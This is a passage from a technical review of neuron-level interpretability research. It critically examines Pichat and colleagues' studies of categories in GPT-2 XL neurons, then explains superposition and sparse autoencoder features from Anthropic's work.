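A month later, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) used the same data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* to see whether neighbours become more alike towards the top of the ranking. For each neuron, they compared the 21 least active pairs of neighbours with the 21 most active.

| Result with GPT-2 XL's embeddings | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, least active pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
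| Average cosine, most active pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Neurons whose most active pairs are more alike | 76% | 82% |
| Neurons with a significant difference | 30% | 37% |
| Average size of the difference (Cliff's delta) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average rank correlation between activation and cosine | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random pair from the top is more alike than a random pair from the bottom, minus the chance of the reverse. A delta of 0.17 means that the top pair is more alike about 58 or 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Averaged over all neurons, the cosine barely changes among the 40 least active core tokens and rises fastest among the 20 most active. It peaks at 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

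To explain this "categorical convergence", Pichat and colleagues suppose that each neuron combines several sub-categories from the neurons before it. A token that activates the neuron weakly may belong to only one sub-category, while a token that activates it strongly belongs to several at once, which narrows the range of meanings it can have. They compare the strongly activating tokens to Rosch's prototypes. They also note that OpenAI's labels scored worse when GPT-4's input included weaker activations as well, as one would expect if the weakly activating tokens were more mixed in meaning.

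The trend seems real, because most neurons show it in all four embedding models, but it is small, and in most neurons the difference was not significant. The counts of significant neurons may also be inaccurate, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent, while each token usually appears in two neighbouring pairs.

The evidence for prototypes is weaker. A prototype is the member nearest the centre of its category, but the study only compared tokens next to each other in the ranking. A more direct test would average the embeddings of a neuron's 100 core tokens and check whether the tokens that activate the neuron most lie nearest to that average. Researchers could also ask people how typical each token is of the group, as Rosch did with human categories.

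### Would random weights do the same?

Some convergence may follow from the way any neuron works. Let x and y be two tokens' embeddings and w the neuron's input weights, all scaled to length 1. Then

cos(x, y) = (w · x)(w · y) + r

where r is the overlap between the parts of x and y that do not lie along w. In layer 0 the neuron's input is still fairly close to the token's embedding, so its activation roughly follows w · x. If w · x and w · y are both 0.3, the first term is 0.09. If both are 0.4, it is 0.16. The more strongly two tokens activate the neuron, the more alike they will be, unless r falls enough to cancel the rise.

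The same formula applies to random weights. Tokens that score highly along a random direction share a component along it, which raises the cosine similarities between them, although the rise might be smaller than in a trained neuron. The three outside embedding models also show convergence, which suggests that the top tokens are closer in meaning. But this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation of a shared component, because tokens that are close together in GPT-2 XL's embeddings often have related meanings anyway.

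To measure the difference, one would replace each neuron's weights with random ones, find the new top 100 tokens and repeat the analysis. None of the studies reports this control, or one that shuffles the activations among a neuron's core tokens to show how much of each result arises by chance. The October paper uses the term "control neurons" for examples that it presents in full, such as neuron 0 in each layer.

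The test with the most reasonable baseline counts the neurons in which similarity rises with activation. The group compared this count with an even split, the result expected if similarity and activation were unrelated. The comparison supports a real trend, but it can't show whether the trend reflects a category learned in training or would also appear with a random direction.

### Sub-categories and activation zones

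If neuron 113 combines sweet and addictive things with countries, the two groups might activate it at different strengths. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) looked for such distinct ranges of activation strength in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*. The "attention" in the title is an analogy to human attention, not a reference to a transformer's attention heads.

They divided each neuron's core tokens into five clusters by meaning, once from the embeddings and once by prompting a GPT-4 model, and compared the clusters' activations. They kept only neurons whose clusters were large enough for the statistical test, about a third of each layer. Activation differed significantly between the embedding clusters in 21% of these neurons in layer 0 and 31% in layer 1, and between the GPT-4 clusters in 18% and 30%. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some neurons seem to have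 sub-categories with different typical activations, but the test detected no difference in most of the neurons tested.

The effect sizes look more impressive. Between the least and the most active cluster, the average gap ranged from 0.82 to 1.09 standard deviations, depending on the layer and the clustering method. However, the group ranked the clusters by activation before comparing them, and the top and bottom of any ranking will differ. Suppose someone deals 100 tokens at random into five groups of 20 and picks out the groups with the highest and lowest averages. The expected gap is

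2.33 × 1/√20 ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

where 1/√20 is the typical error in a group's average and 2.33 is the expected spread of five draws from a bell curve. Clusters of unequal size would push the figure higher. More than half of the smallest reported gap could therefore come from the ranking.

Pichat and colleagues also measured how far the clusters overlap. For each cluster they took the span from its least active token to its most active one and calculated

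overlap ratio = core tokens within the span / core tokens in the cluster

A cluster that shared its activation zone with no other cluster would have a ratio of 1. The averages were between 4.9 and 5.1 in layer 0 and between 4.5 and 4.7 in layer 1. Five random groups of 20 would have a ratio of about 4.6, because each would typically span 92 of the 100 tokens. By this measure, the sub-categories are about as mixed as random groups. The measure is crude, since one outlying token can widen a cluster's span, so it doesn't contradict the modest differences in average activation.

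Pichat and colleagues also divided each ranking of tokens by activation into quarters and measured how similar the tokens in each quarter were. From the least active quarter to the most active, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.39 in layer 0 and from 0.38 to 0.43 in layer 1. They call the match between activation and meaning "tenuous" and say that it exists only among tokens with very high activations.

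They nevertheless describe the neuron as using its activation to pick out an important group of tokens for the next layer. This claim about the neuron's role faces a difficulty, because a neuron passes on only one number. At an activation of 2.25, neuron 113 adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the token is "vanilla" or "Denmark". Later layers can distinguish the two only from other information in the stream. To have a distinct effect through this neuron alone, a sub-category would need an activation zone largely to itself, and the overlap ratios suggest that such zones are rare.

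### The choice of embeddings

The group measured similarity with GPT-2 XL's own embeddings because another model divides up language in its own way, so its embeddings might show a mismatch between the two models and reveal little about the neuron. The choice affected some results, including an October test of whether tied pairs were much less alike than the neuron's most similar pair. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, 81% of layer 0 neurons met the criterion, compared with between 3% and 15% for the three outside models. The group trusts the GPT-2 XL figures more because those embeddings distinguish more sharply between tokens and use the same tokenisation as the data.

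Even the model's own embeddings may be the wrong ones to use, because they represent a token before any layer has processed it. A layer 1 neuron receives the residual stream after attention and an earlier MLP have added to it, and by then two tokens with dissimilar embeddings could be close together. Pichat and colleagues concede in the March paper that their approach could be considered "biased, self-referential, and anthropomorphic". They suggest repeating the work with the inputs that each layer receives and expect that this might reveal a stronger match, though it could also reveal a weaker one.

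### Could a category be wrong?

A list of core tokens can't turn out to be wrong when someone tests it on new words, as a plain label can, because the researchers took the list from the activations.

Pichat and colleagues' account of polysemantic neurons makes the category reading even harder to disprove. They argue that a neuron that responds to both tobacco and Croatia may look mixed only because people have no word for what the two share. OpenAI's researchers had raised a similar possibility. But the account fits almost any list of tokens if dissimilar tokens are taken as signs of a category foreign to human thought and similar ones as the category's prototypes.

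Reading a neuron as a category would be more informative if researchers could use it to predict which tokens belong to the category. They could work out a neuron's sub-categories from half of its core tokens, predict which unseen tokens should activate it and how strongly, and compare these predictions with those made from a plain label. Liu and colleagues' multiple labels for Llama neurons could provide a further comparison.

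In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) propose that a neuron is a small space of its own, with axes that come from the neurons feeding into it. They offer this explanation of polysemantic neurons as an alternative to superposition. The token studies cannot show which explanation is right, because a neuron that stores several unrelated features would also respond equally strongly to unrelated tokens.

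### Interventions and outside tests

None of the three studies changed a neuron's activation to see what happened to the output, so they support only claims about which inputs activate a neuron. The later *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a language model up to 100 pieces of text for each group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, along with the three most likely next tokens before and after ablating the group. The description has to include how ablation changes the prediction. A similar test on neuron 113 could show whether ablating it has the same effect after "tobacco" as after "Croatia".

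No group outside Neocognition appears to have repeated the three studies. The nearest outside test is *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which studied several models on text-classification datasets. It found that even the neurons most important for a given concept also responded to other concepts, but that each concept's activations formed a distinct, roughly bell-shaped distribution with little overlap.

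Pichat and colleagues cite this result in their discussion of polysemantic neurons. It fits their general idea that a neuron has internal segments, but it is harder to reconcile with their measurements, in which the segments overlapped almost completely. The difference may come from the methods. Haider and colleagues started from concepts in labelled datasets, while Pichat and colleagues clustered the 100 most activating tokens for neurons in two early layers. Applying both methods to the same neurons would help to test this explanation.

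Another useful check would be to retrain the model from a different random seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares neurons' activations on 100 million tokens across five training runs and finds that only 1 to 5% of neurons have a counterpart that consistently activates on the same inputs. Those neurons usually have clear interpretations. If the categories in layers 0 and 1 rarely recurred across runs, their extensions would describe one copy of GPT-2 XL and might reveal little about how such models generally divide up language.

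## Where a neuron's category comes from: weights from one layer to the next

The token studies describe a neuron's category but don't explain how the neuron got it. Pichat's group therefore tried to derive the category of each layer 1 neuron in GPT-2 XL from the categories of the layer 0 neurons that feed into it. *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weighted sum that every neuron computes and gives each part of the sum a psychological name.

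### Priming, attention and phasing

The group writes a neuron's input as

input = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In this version, the x's are the activations of neurons in the preceding MLP layer, which the group calls precursors. Each w is the weight connecting one precursor to the target neuron in the next layer, and b is the target's bias.

Suppose a target neuron has two precursors and a bias of −0.9. One precursor responds to colours and has a weight of 0.8, and the other responds to fruit and has a weight of 0.6.

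| Token | "Colours" activation | "Fruit" activation | Weighted sum | Sum plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| red | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| banana | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.68 | −0.22 |

With ReLU as the nonlinearity, only "orange" activates the target. (GPT-2 XL uses a smoother function, GELU, which lets slightly negative values through.)

The group calls the effect of the x's "priming". In psychology, priming means that one word makes a related word easier to process, as "doctor" does for "nurse". Here, a token that strongly activates a precursor is more likely to activate the target. If the "colours" activation on "orange" fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the weighted sum would be 0.86 and "orange" would no longer pass.

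The group uses "attention" to mean the effect of the weights w, which is unrelated to a transformer's attention heads. A large weight makes the target more sensitive to that precursor. If the weight on "fruit" fell from 0.6 to 0.1, "orange" would have a sum of 0.81 and would fail again.

Phasing is the effect of adding the terms together. "Orange" gets 0.72 from one precursor and 0.54 from the other, and neither alone is enough to pass. But a token can also pass without phasing. One with an activation of 1.2 on "colours" and none on "fruit" would have a sum of 0.96, which is enough.

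The bias has no psychological name in this scheme, although it can change the kind of category that results. If the bias were −0.5, all three tokens would pass, at 0.76, 0.30 and 0.18. The target would respond to colours and to fruit, and most strongly to words that are both. The group calls this second pattern complementation, in which each precursor supplies different tokens, and attributes it to attention. It calls the first pattern intersection and attributes it to phasing. In this example, however, only the bias differs between the two patterns, and the weights are the same.

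### Clipping and restructuring

A target rarely responds to everything that activates a precursor. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection "clipping", by analogy with cutting a figure out of its background in a photograph. Any of a precursor's 100 core tokens that are also among the target's 100 are called taken-tokens, and the rest are called left-tokens. In the example, the target takes "orange" from "colours" and leaves "red".

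In one real case, target neuron 10 takes the tokens "reimburse", "subsidy", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare" from precursor 3537. These tokens clearly relate to health insurance. Other groups, such as "ID", "pid" and "IDA", are based on spelling or sound.

*Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) then looks at how several clipped groups combine into a new category. Its main example is neuron 121 in layer 1, labelled "unverified assertions". One of the neuron's precursors responds to legal vocabulary, including "patent", "lawsuit" and "defendant", but neuron 121 takes mostly words such as "accusations" and "alleging". Two other precursors have the vague labels "document elements" and "linguistic elements". Some tokens are taken from more than one precursor, which is the pattern phasing would produce. "Claim" and "allegedly" are among those taken from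 all three, while "purported" and "reportedly" come from two.

The labels fit other neurons less well. The group calls neuron 49 "catastrophic phenomena". Of the tokens from a precursor labelled "current affairs", neuron 49's top 100 includes "malware", "ransomware" and "nightmare", but not "typhoon", "tornado" and "wildfire". A tornado is surely a better example of a catastrophe than malware. The excluded tokens may still activate neuron 49 to some extent, but we would not have predicted this selection from the label.

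Neuron 1 is meant to illustrate complementation. It takes "Argentine", "Luis" and "Juan" from one precursor, "transfer" and "stint" from another, and "goalkeeper", "relegation" and "Cardiff" from a third. The group's label is "cultural and social contexts". A football fan might see these words as one subject, because they are all common in reports about players and their clubs, and in that case the three groups are less separate than they look. GPT-4o sorted the tokens into named groups for this study, so the apparent number of sub-categories depends partly on how it divides up words.

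Pichat and colleagues compare restructuring to what the psychologist Jean Piaget called reflective abstraction, in which people take a structure from their own mental activity and rebuild it at a higher level. Piaget's example was the move from arithmetic to algebra. They also describe the weighted sum as a "theorem-in-action", Vergnaud's term for an unspoken rule that people rely on when they act. These comparisons may help a psychologist picture the process, but they add no predictions beyond those we can make from the weighted sum.

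### Near-perfect correlations

To test the three factors, Pichat and colleagues used all 6,400 neurons in layer 1 as targets. For each target, they chose the 10 precursors with the highest connection weights, out of 6,400 in layer 0. They examined the target's 100 core tokens, leaving out those that activated none of the chosen precursors. The main results are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the orders are the same.

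| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A token's activation rank in the target, and its total activation in the precursors (priming) | 0.94 |
| A token's activation rank in the target, and the total weight of the precursors that share it (attention) | 0.999 |
| A precursor's weight rank, and the number of tokens the target takes from it (attention) | 0.989 |
| A precursor's weight rank, and the range of those tokens' activations in the target (attention) | 0.988 |
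| A token's activation in the target, and the number of precursors that share it (phasing) | 0.989 |

Correlations this high are unusual in research on neurons, and averaging probably explains much of their size. For priming and attention, the group compared ranks with averages taken over thousands of neurons. If the correlation within each neuron were only 0.1 and the rest were independent noise, averaging over 6,400 neurons would divide the noise by 80 and raise the correlation to about 0.99. The group's plots for individual neurons show a weaker relationship. The results therefore support a general tendency, but they reveal little about how well the factors predict the behaviour of any one neuron.

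Phasing has better support, because the group also tested it separately in each target. The correlation was positive in 99.45% of targets and averaged 0.976. That average may be inflated. The number of precursors sharing a token is a whole number no greater than 10, so many tokens must tie, and a correlation this close to 1 is hard to get with many ties unless the activations at each number were averaged first.

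The measures also overlap. The group measured attention by adding up, for each token, the weights of the precursors that share it. In the invented example this gives "orange" 1.4, "red" 0.8 and "banana" 0.6. "Orange" comes first because two precursors share it, which is phasing. A test of attention alone would compare tokens that have the same number of precursors but different weights.

The result about ranges has a similar problem. Pichat and colleagues argue that a large weight spreads out the activations of the taken-tokens, so that the target distinguishes between them more sharply. They compare this to a psychological model in which paying attention to a dimension, such as size, makes differences along it seem larger. But targets also take more tokens from precursors with larger weights, and a larger sample usually has a wider range. Two random draws from a bell curve are on average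 1.1 standard deviations apart, while the highest and lowest of ten draws are 3.1 apart. The standard deviation would have been a better measure because it doesn't grow in this way.

Pichat and colleagues then put all three factors into one regression, which gave standardised coefficients of 0.86 for phasing, 0.65 for priming and 0.56 for attention. Taken one at a time, the factors accounted for 74%, 54% and 75% of the variation. These shares add up to more than 200%, so the factors must largely measure the same thing. They suspect this too, and say the regression should be treated as illustrative only.

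### Are clipped groups more alike?

Pichat and colleagues predicted that taken-tokens would be more similar to one another in meaning than the tokens left behind (left-tokens). They tested this on the 9,007 precursor-target pairs with at least six taken-tokens. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the average cosine similarity was 0.537 among taken-tokens and 0.394 among left-tokens, and the taken-tokens were more alike in 94% of the pairs. The difference was smaller with an embedding model from Alibaba (0.681 and 0.581) and almost disappeared with BERT (0.907 and 0.892).

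This gap is larger than most of those in the group's single-neuron studies, but it needs the same control. Tokens that activate two neurons meet two conditions, so they are likely to have more in common than tokens that meet only one, and this would be true for almost any second neuron. The group could repeat the comparison with layer 1 neurons that are only weakly connected to the precursor. If the tokens shared with those neurons were just as alike, the connection weight would explain little of the gap.

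The other 54,993 pairs (86%) had fewer than six taken-tokens. Pichat and colleagues see this as evidence that targets are selective. Six shared tokens is far above chance, because two random sets of 100 from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would share only 0.2 on average. But the low counts could also mean that the strongest precursors explain little of the target's category. If a target shares three tokens with each of its ten precursors, at least 70 of its 100 core tokens come from somewhere else.

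The group also mapped the core tokens of 1,610 pairs in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. In 87% of the maps, the average positions of the taken-tokens and the left-tokens fell in different quarters. Two points placed at random would do so 75% of the time, but that baseline is too low here. The two sets of tokens make up the whole map, so their average positions always lie on opposite sides of the overall average, even if tokens are assigned to the sets at random. Shuffling the labels would show how much of the 87% this explains. A second analysis reduced the 1,600 embedding dimensions to a few combined axes, but it had only 100 tokens for each precursor, and the group advises caution.

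The restructuring study reports three more properties:

- **Partial confluence.** Groups that a target takes from different precursors had an average cosine similarity of 0.453 with each other. That lies between the 0.537 found within a single taken group and the 0.399 found among all of a precursor's core tokens. The groups therefore seem to overlap in meaning without being the same.
- **Activational dispersion.** Taken-tokens don't have closely matching activations in either the precursor or the target. Pichat and colleagues concluded this because the average gap between their activations usually exceeded the first quartile of the gaps among all core tokens. Randomly chosen tokens would normally pass this test as well, since an average gap is usually larger than a first quartile.
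- **Categorical distancing.** The token groups within a target differ from those within its precursors. In 99.8% of 138,367 comparisons, a precursor's group was less similar to a target's group than to itself. GPT-4o had formed the groups by putting related tokens together, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Only the first of these says much about how categories combine, and it matters for the group's explanation of polysemantic neurons.

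### Polysemy without superposition

The superposition hypothesis attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of space. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat and colleagues attribute them to the neurons' precursors, each of which supplies a different sub-category, and call this account "alternative, but not contradictory".

They describe the neuron as a "categorical vector space" with one axis for each sub-category. In the invented example, a token's two weighted activations can serve as its coordinates, so "orange" is at (0.72, 0.54), "red" at (0.80, 0) and "banana" at (0.08, 0.60). Adding a token's coordinates and the bias gives the target's input. The group says the axes are not at right angles, because sub-categories from different precursors partly overlap in meaning. "Orange" lies where two sub-categories meet, and the group had already used such intersections to explain why a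 neuron's most active tokens are similar.

The mathematical language is loose. The axes of a vector space form a basis only if none of them is a combination of the others. Ten precursors might meet this condition. But if the axes are the directions in which precursors write to the residual stream, all 6,400 could not, because the stream has only 1,600 dimensions. The space also describes only the neuron's input, because the neuron's output is a single number.

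In many cases the two accounts describe the same weights and activations. For example, three precursors of neuron 121 respond to "claim" and "allegedly". Pichat and colleagues interpret this as three categories intersecting at those words. A researcher who believes in superposition could say that the model spreads one feature for allegations across the three neurons. Under both accounts, a neuron can also look clearer when researchers read only its strongest activations.

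The two explanations should lead to different predictions for models with more neurons. If neurons are polysemantic because the model has too few of them for its features, polysemantic neurons should become rarer as the MLP gets wider and the number of features stays the same. The precursor account gives no reason to expect this, because a neuron with several strong precursors and a lenient bias will respond to several things however many neurons there are. Training models that differ only in MLP width could help distinguish the two explanations.

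The accounts also differ on what causes a neuron's strongest activations. On the precursor account, these should come from tokens that belong to several sub-categories at once. Superposition works best when few features are active together, so on that account the strongest activations should more often come from one very active feature. To test this, researchers would have to identify the sub-categories and features without looking at the neuron. Otherwise they could count the three precursors of neuron 121 as three sub-categories or as one feature, whichever suited their theory.

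A third test would be to ablate a precursor. If each precursor supplies its own sub-category, the ablation should remove that sub-category from the target and leave the others mostly intact. If features are spread over many neurons, the ablation should slightly weaken the target's response to several kinds of token. The group's studies include no ablations, so they do not yet support one account over the other.

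### What lies between the two layers

The whole explanation depends on the connection weight, but GPT-2 XL has no direct connection between one MLP layer and the next, only the residual stream. The group therefore uses a weight that OpenAI's researchers calculated from the neurons' own weights:

w = u₁g₁v₁ + u₂g₂v₂ + … + u₁₆₀₀g₁₆₀₀v₁₆₀₀

Here the u's are the precursor's output weights, the v's are the target's input weights, and the g's are fixed multipliers, called gains, that the model applies just before the second MLP. The weight is high if the precursor writes to the stream in a direction that the target detects. This is a sensible measure of the direct path between two neurons, but the target's full input is closer to

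input = (w₁x₁ + … + w₆₄₀₀x₆₄₀₀ + e + a₀ + a₁) / s + b

where e is what the target reads from the token's embedding and position, a₀ and a₁ are what it reads from the outputs of the first two attention layers, and s is the normaliser, a measure of how spread out the numbers in the stream are. (This leaves out a few constants and a step that subtracts the stream's average.)

The normaliser alone can change which tokens activate the target. Suppose s is 2 for "orange" and 0.8 for "red". The input for "orange" becomes 1.26/2 − 0.9 = −0.27, while the input for "red" becomes 0.80/0.8 − 0.9 = 0.10. Now "red" activates the target and "orange" does not, although no weight or precursor activation has changed. The real normaliser may vary less than this, but the studies do not measure it.

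Attention matters because it brings in information from other words. The second attention layer sits between the first and second MLPs, so it can copy information from "insurance" to "claim" before the target processes "claim". It can also carry a precursor's output from one position to another, which the connection weight doesn't measure. The group's token averages don't show these effects of context.

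The embedding is a more serious difficulty because it offers another explanation for the taken-tokens. The target reads the token's embedding directly as well as through the precursors. Gerstner and Schütze found that some neurons in other models write along the same direction they detect. If a precursor does this, a high connection weight means the target detects that direction too. Both neurons may then respond to "allegedly" because the direction is already in its embedding, and the precursor may contribute very little. In that case, shared tokens would show that the two neurons detect similar things, but not that one gets its category from the other.

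The studies also leave out most of the 6,400 precursors, including all those with negative weights. A target's category could exclude "red" because a third precursor, perhaps one for traffic lights, lowers the target's input. That would also be a form of clipping, but the third precursor wouldn't appear in a list of the ten highest weights.

For these reasons, the group's account is a claim about local connections. It identifies pairs of neurons in which one is well placed to influence the other, while a circuit has to explain something the model does. To find out whether precursor 3721, the one for legal vocabulary, helps to produce the category of neuron 121, researchers could run GPT-2 XL on sentences containing "allegedly" and ablate the precursor. If the precursor acts mainly through its direct connection to neuron 121, that neuron's input should fall by about w × x / s. If the ablation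 hardly affected neuron 121, the neuron's response to allegations would have to come mainly from other precursors, from attention or from the embedding. Researchers would also have to ablate neuron 121 and see whether the model's predictions change.

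## Replacing neurons with features: the 512-neuron layer

Pichat and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by the precursors that feed into them. Many researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis because of the rival explanation, superposition. If a model stores more features than it has neurons, each feature can't have its own neuron, so it makes sense to look for the directions that represent the features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when a network would store features this way.

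### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store five features in two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. A neuron in the following layer reads the plane through its input weights. If those weights lie along feature 1, the neuron's weighted sum for each feature is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos 0° = 1, cos 72° = 0.31, cos 144° = −0.81, cos 216° = −0.81, cos 288° = 0.31

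ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the neuron responds strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5. If these were Arabic text, legal language and recipes, the neuron would look polysemantic even though each feature had its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues call the unwanted readings interference. We can check whether the extra features are worth the interference by using five hypothetical neurons, one along each feature, to estimate the original values. Each feature appears alone at a strength of 1, and we add up the squared errors over all five cases.

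| How the network stores the features | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three dropped | 3 |
| Five at 72 degrees, no nonlinearity | 7.5 |
| Five at 72 degrees, with ReLU | 0.95 |
| Five at 72 degrees, with ReLU and a bias of −0.31 | 0.48 |

Each dropped feature adds 1 to the squared error. Without a nonlinearity, each stored feature causes four false readings, which add 0.31² + 0.81² + 0.81² + 0.31², or about 1.5. ReLU removes the two large ones. The negative bias removes the other two, but the neuron then outputs 0.69 instead of 1 for its own feature. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

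The table applies only when one feature is present at a time. If features 2 and 5 appear together, the neuron along feature 1 has a weighted sum of 0.62 even though feature 1 is absent. If features 1 and 3 appear together, the sum is only 0.19, and the neuron nearly fails to detect feature 1.

Such mistakes are tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of five features is present half the time, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain at least two. If each is present 10% of the time, the share falls to 8%, and at 1% it is 0.1%. Many properties of text are rare (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example), so a network can store more features with only occasional mistakes.

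Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn this arrangement. With five common features of differing importance, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks have much more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

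### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common kinds of text, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no directions overlap.

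Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had hoped to build models whose neurons each responded to a single concept. They trained some models in which neurons typically activated alone, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They therefore left the model as it was and extracted its features after training.

### Training the autoencoder

They chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They recorded all 512 activations at 8 billion token positions and trained SAEs to reconstruct them. The encoder uses the same formula as before, with ReLU as the nonlinearity. The decoder's formula and the training loss are:

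x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the list of neuron activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and f holds the activations of the m features. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The last term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss in proportion to the total feature activation, and λ sets its strength. Without it, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy its input. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every column at 1, because otherwise training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the activations in f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

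The penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of features, and it can make the SAE miss weak ones entirely. If a single feature has a true strength of a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE therefore records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and a strength of 0.05 as zero.

The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of the analysis covers an SAE with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million test examples, and another 292 activated less than once in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups when they compared features with neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports parallel work based on the same reasoning that if superposition requires sparse features, a search for sparse combinations of directions might recover them.

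### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues examined a few features in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature doesn't activate on some Arabic script, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different Arabic feature.

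Reading individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had an Arabic example among its 20 strongest, and the other 19 were not Arabic. The neuron that best tracked the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the main results on another one-layer model, he found that 4% of features were close to a single neuron, 4% combined between two and ten, and 92% were spread across many.

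Ablating the Arabic feature also makes the model less likely to output Arabic tokens, as expected. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the SAE learns only from the neurons' activations, not from their later effects. But Bricken and colleagues chose features that were easy to test, so they still had to show that typical features were as clear.

### Scoring features against neurons

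One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged examples from the whole range of activation, to avoid the bias towards strong activations that had affected the GPT-2 XL labels. He had to form one interpretation of each unit and rate his confidence in it, how well it fitted the activations and the output effects, and how specific it was. The maximum score was 14, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 units. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

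Two automatic tests also favoured features over neurons. The first followed OpenAI's labelling method, with Anthropic's model Claude in place of GPT-4. Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations, and its predictions were much better for features. In the second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge whether a unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

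The human test had only one judge, who belonged to the research team, and its scale allowed for only one interpretation, so a neuron with two clear meanings would score badly. Still, a gap of 12 points out of 14 is too large to be explained by small differences in judgement. It shows that features are easier to describe than neurons in this model, but not that the model uses those features.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

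In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model. Their largest SAE had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They steered the model by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value, a procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out in detail. It amounts to

x_new = x + (α − fⱼ)dⱼ

where fⱼ is the feature's current activation, α is the chosen value and dⱼ is the feature's direction. Everything else in x stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. With the bridge feature fixed far above its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The experiment showed that SAEs could find features with recognisable effects in a large model, but one vivid example tells us little about the other millions of features.

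### Splitting and absorption

The number of features depends on the size of the SAE. For the 512-neuron layer, the smallest SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. In one large SAE, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different kinds of text.

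The researchers argue that splitting can reveal real distinctions. One of the three base64 features responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The digit feature makes the model much less likely to predict another digit next, which is correct, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that it preferred base64 strings that encode readable text. In their view, a small SAE summarises the model's features and a large one gives more detail, so choosing exactly the right number of features is less important. This is a reasonable defence of features as descriptions, but it is less useful for counting a model's basic units, because the count changes with the SAE.

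Absorption is harder to defend. It occurs when, for example, the elephant feature activates on "elephant" in place of the "begins with e" feature. The L1 penalty encourages this. Suppose the two properties have directions at right angles and each has a strength of 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them can represent both just as accurately with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. A researcher who reads the "begins with e" label will expect that feature to activate on "elephant", and examples of its activations won't reveal that it doesn't.

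### What the features leave out

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer predicted text. The increase in loss was 21% of the increase caused by ablating the whole MLP, so the features recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. The largest SAE recovered 94.5%.

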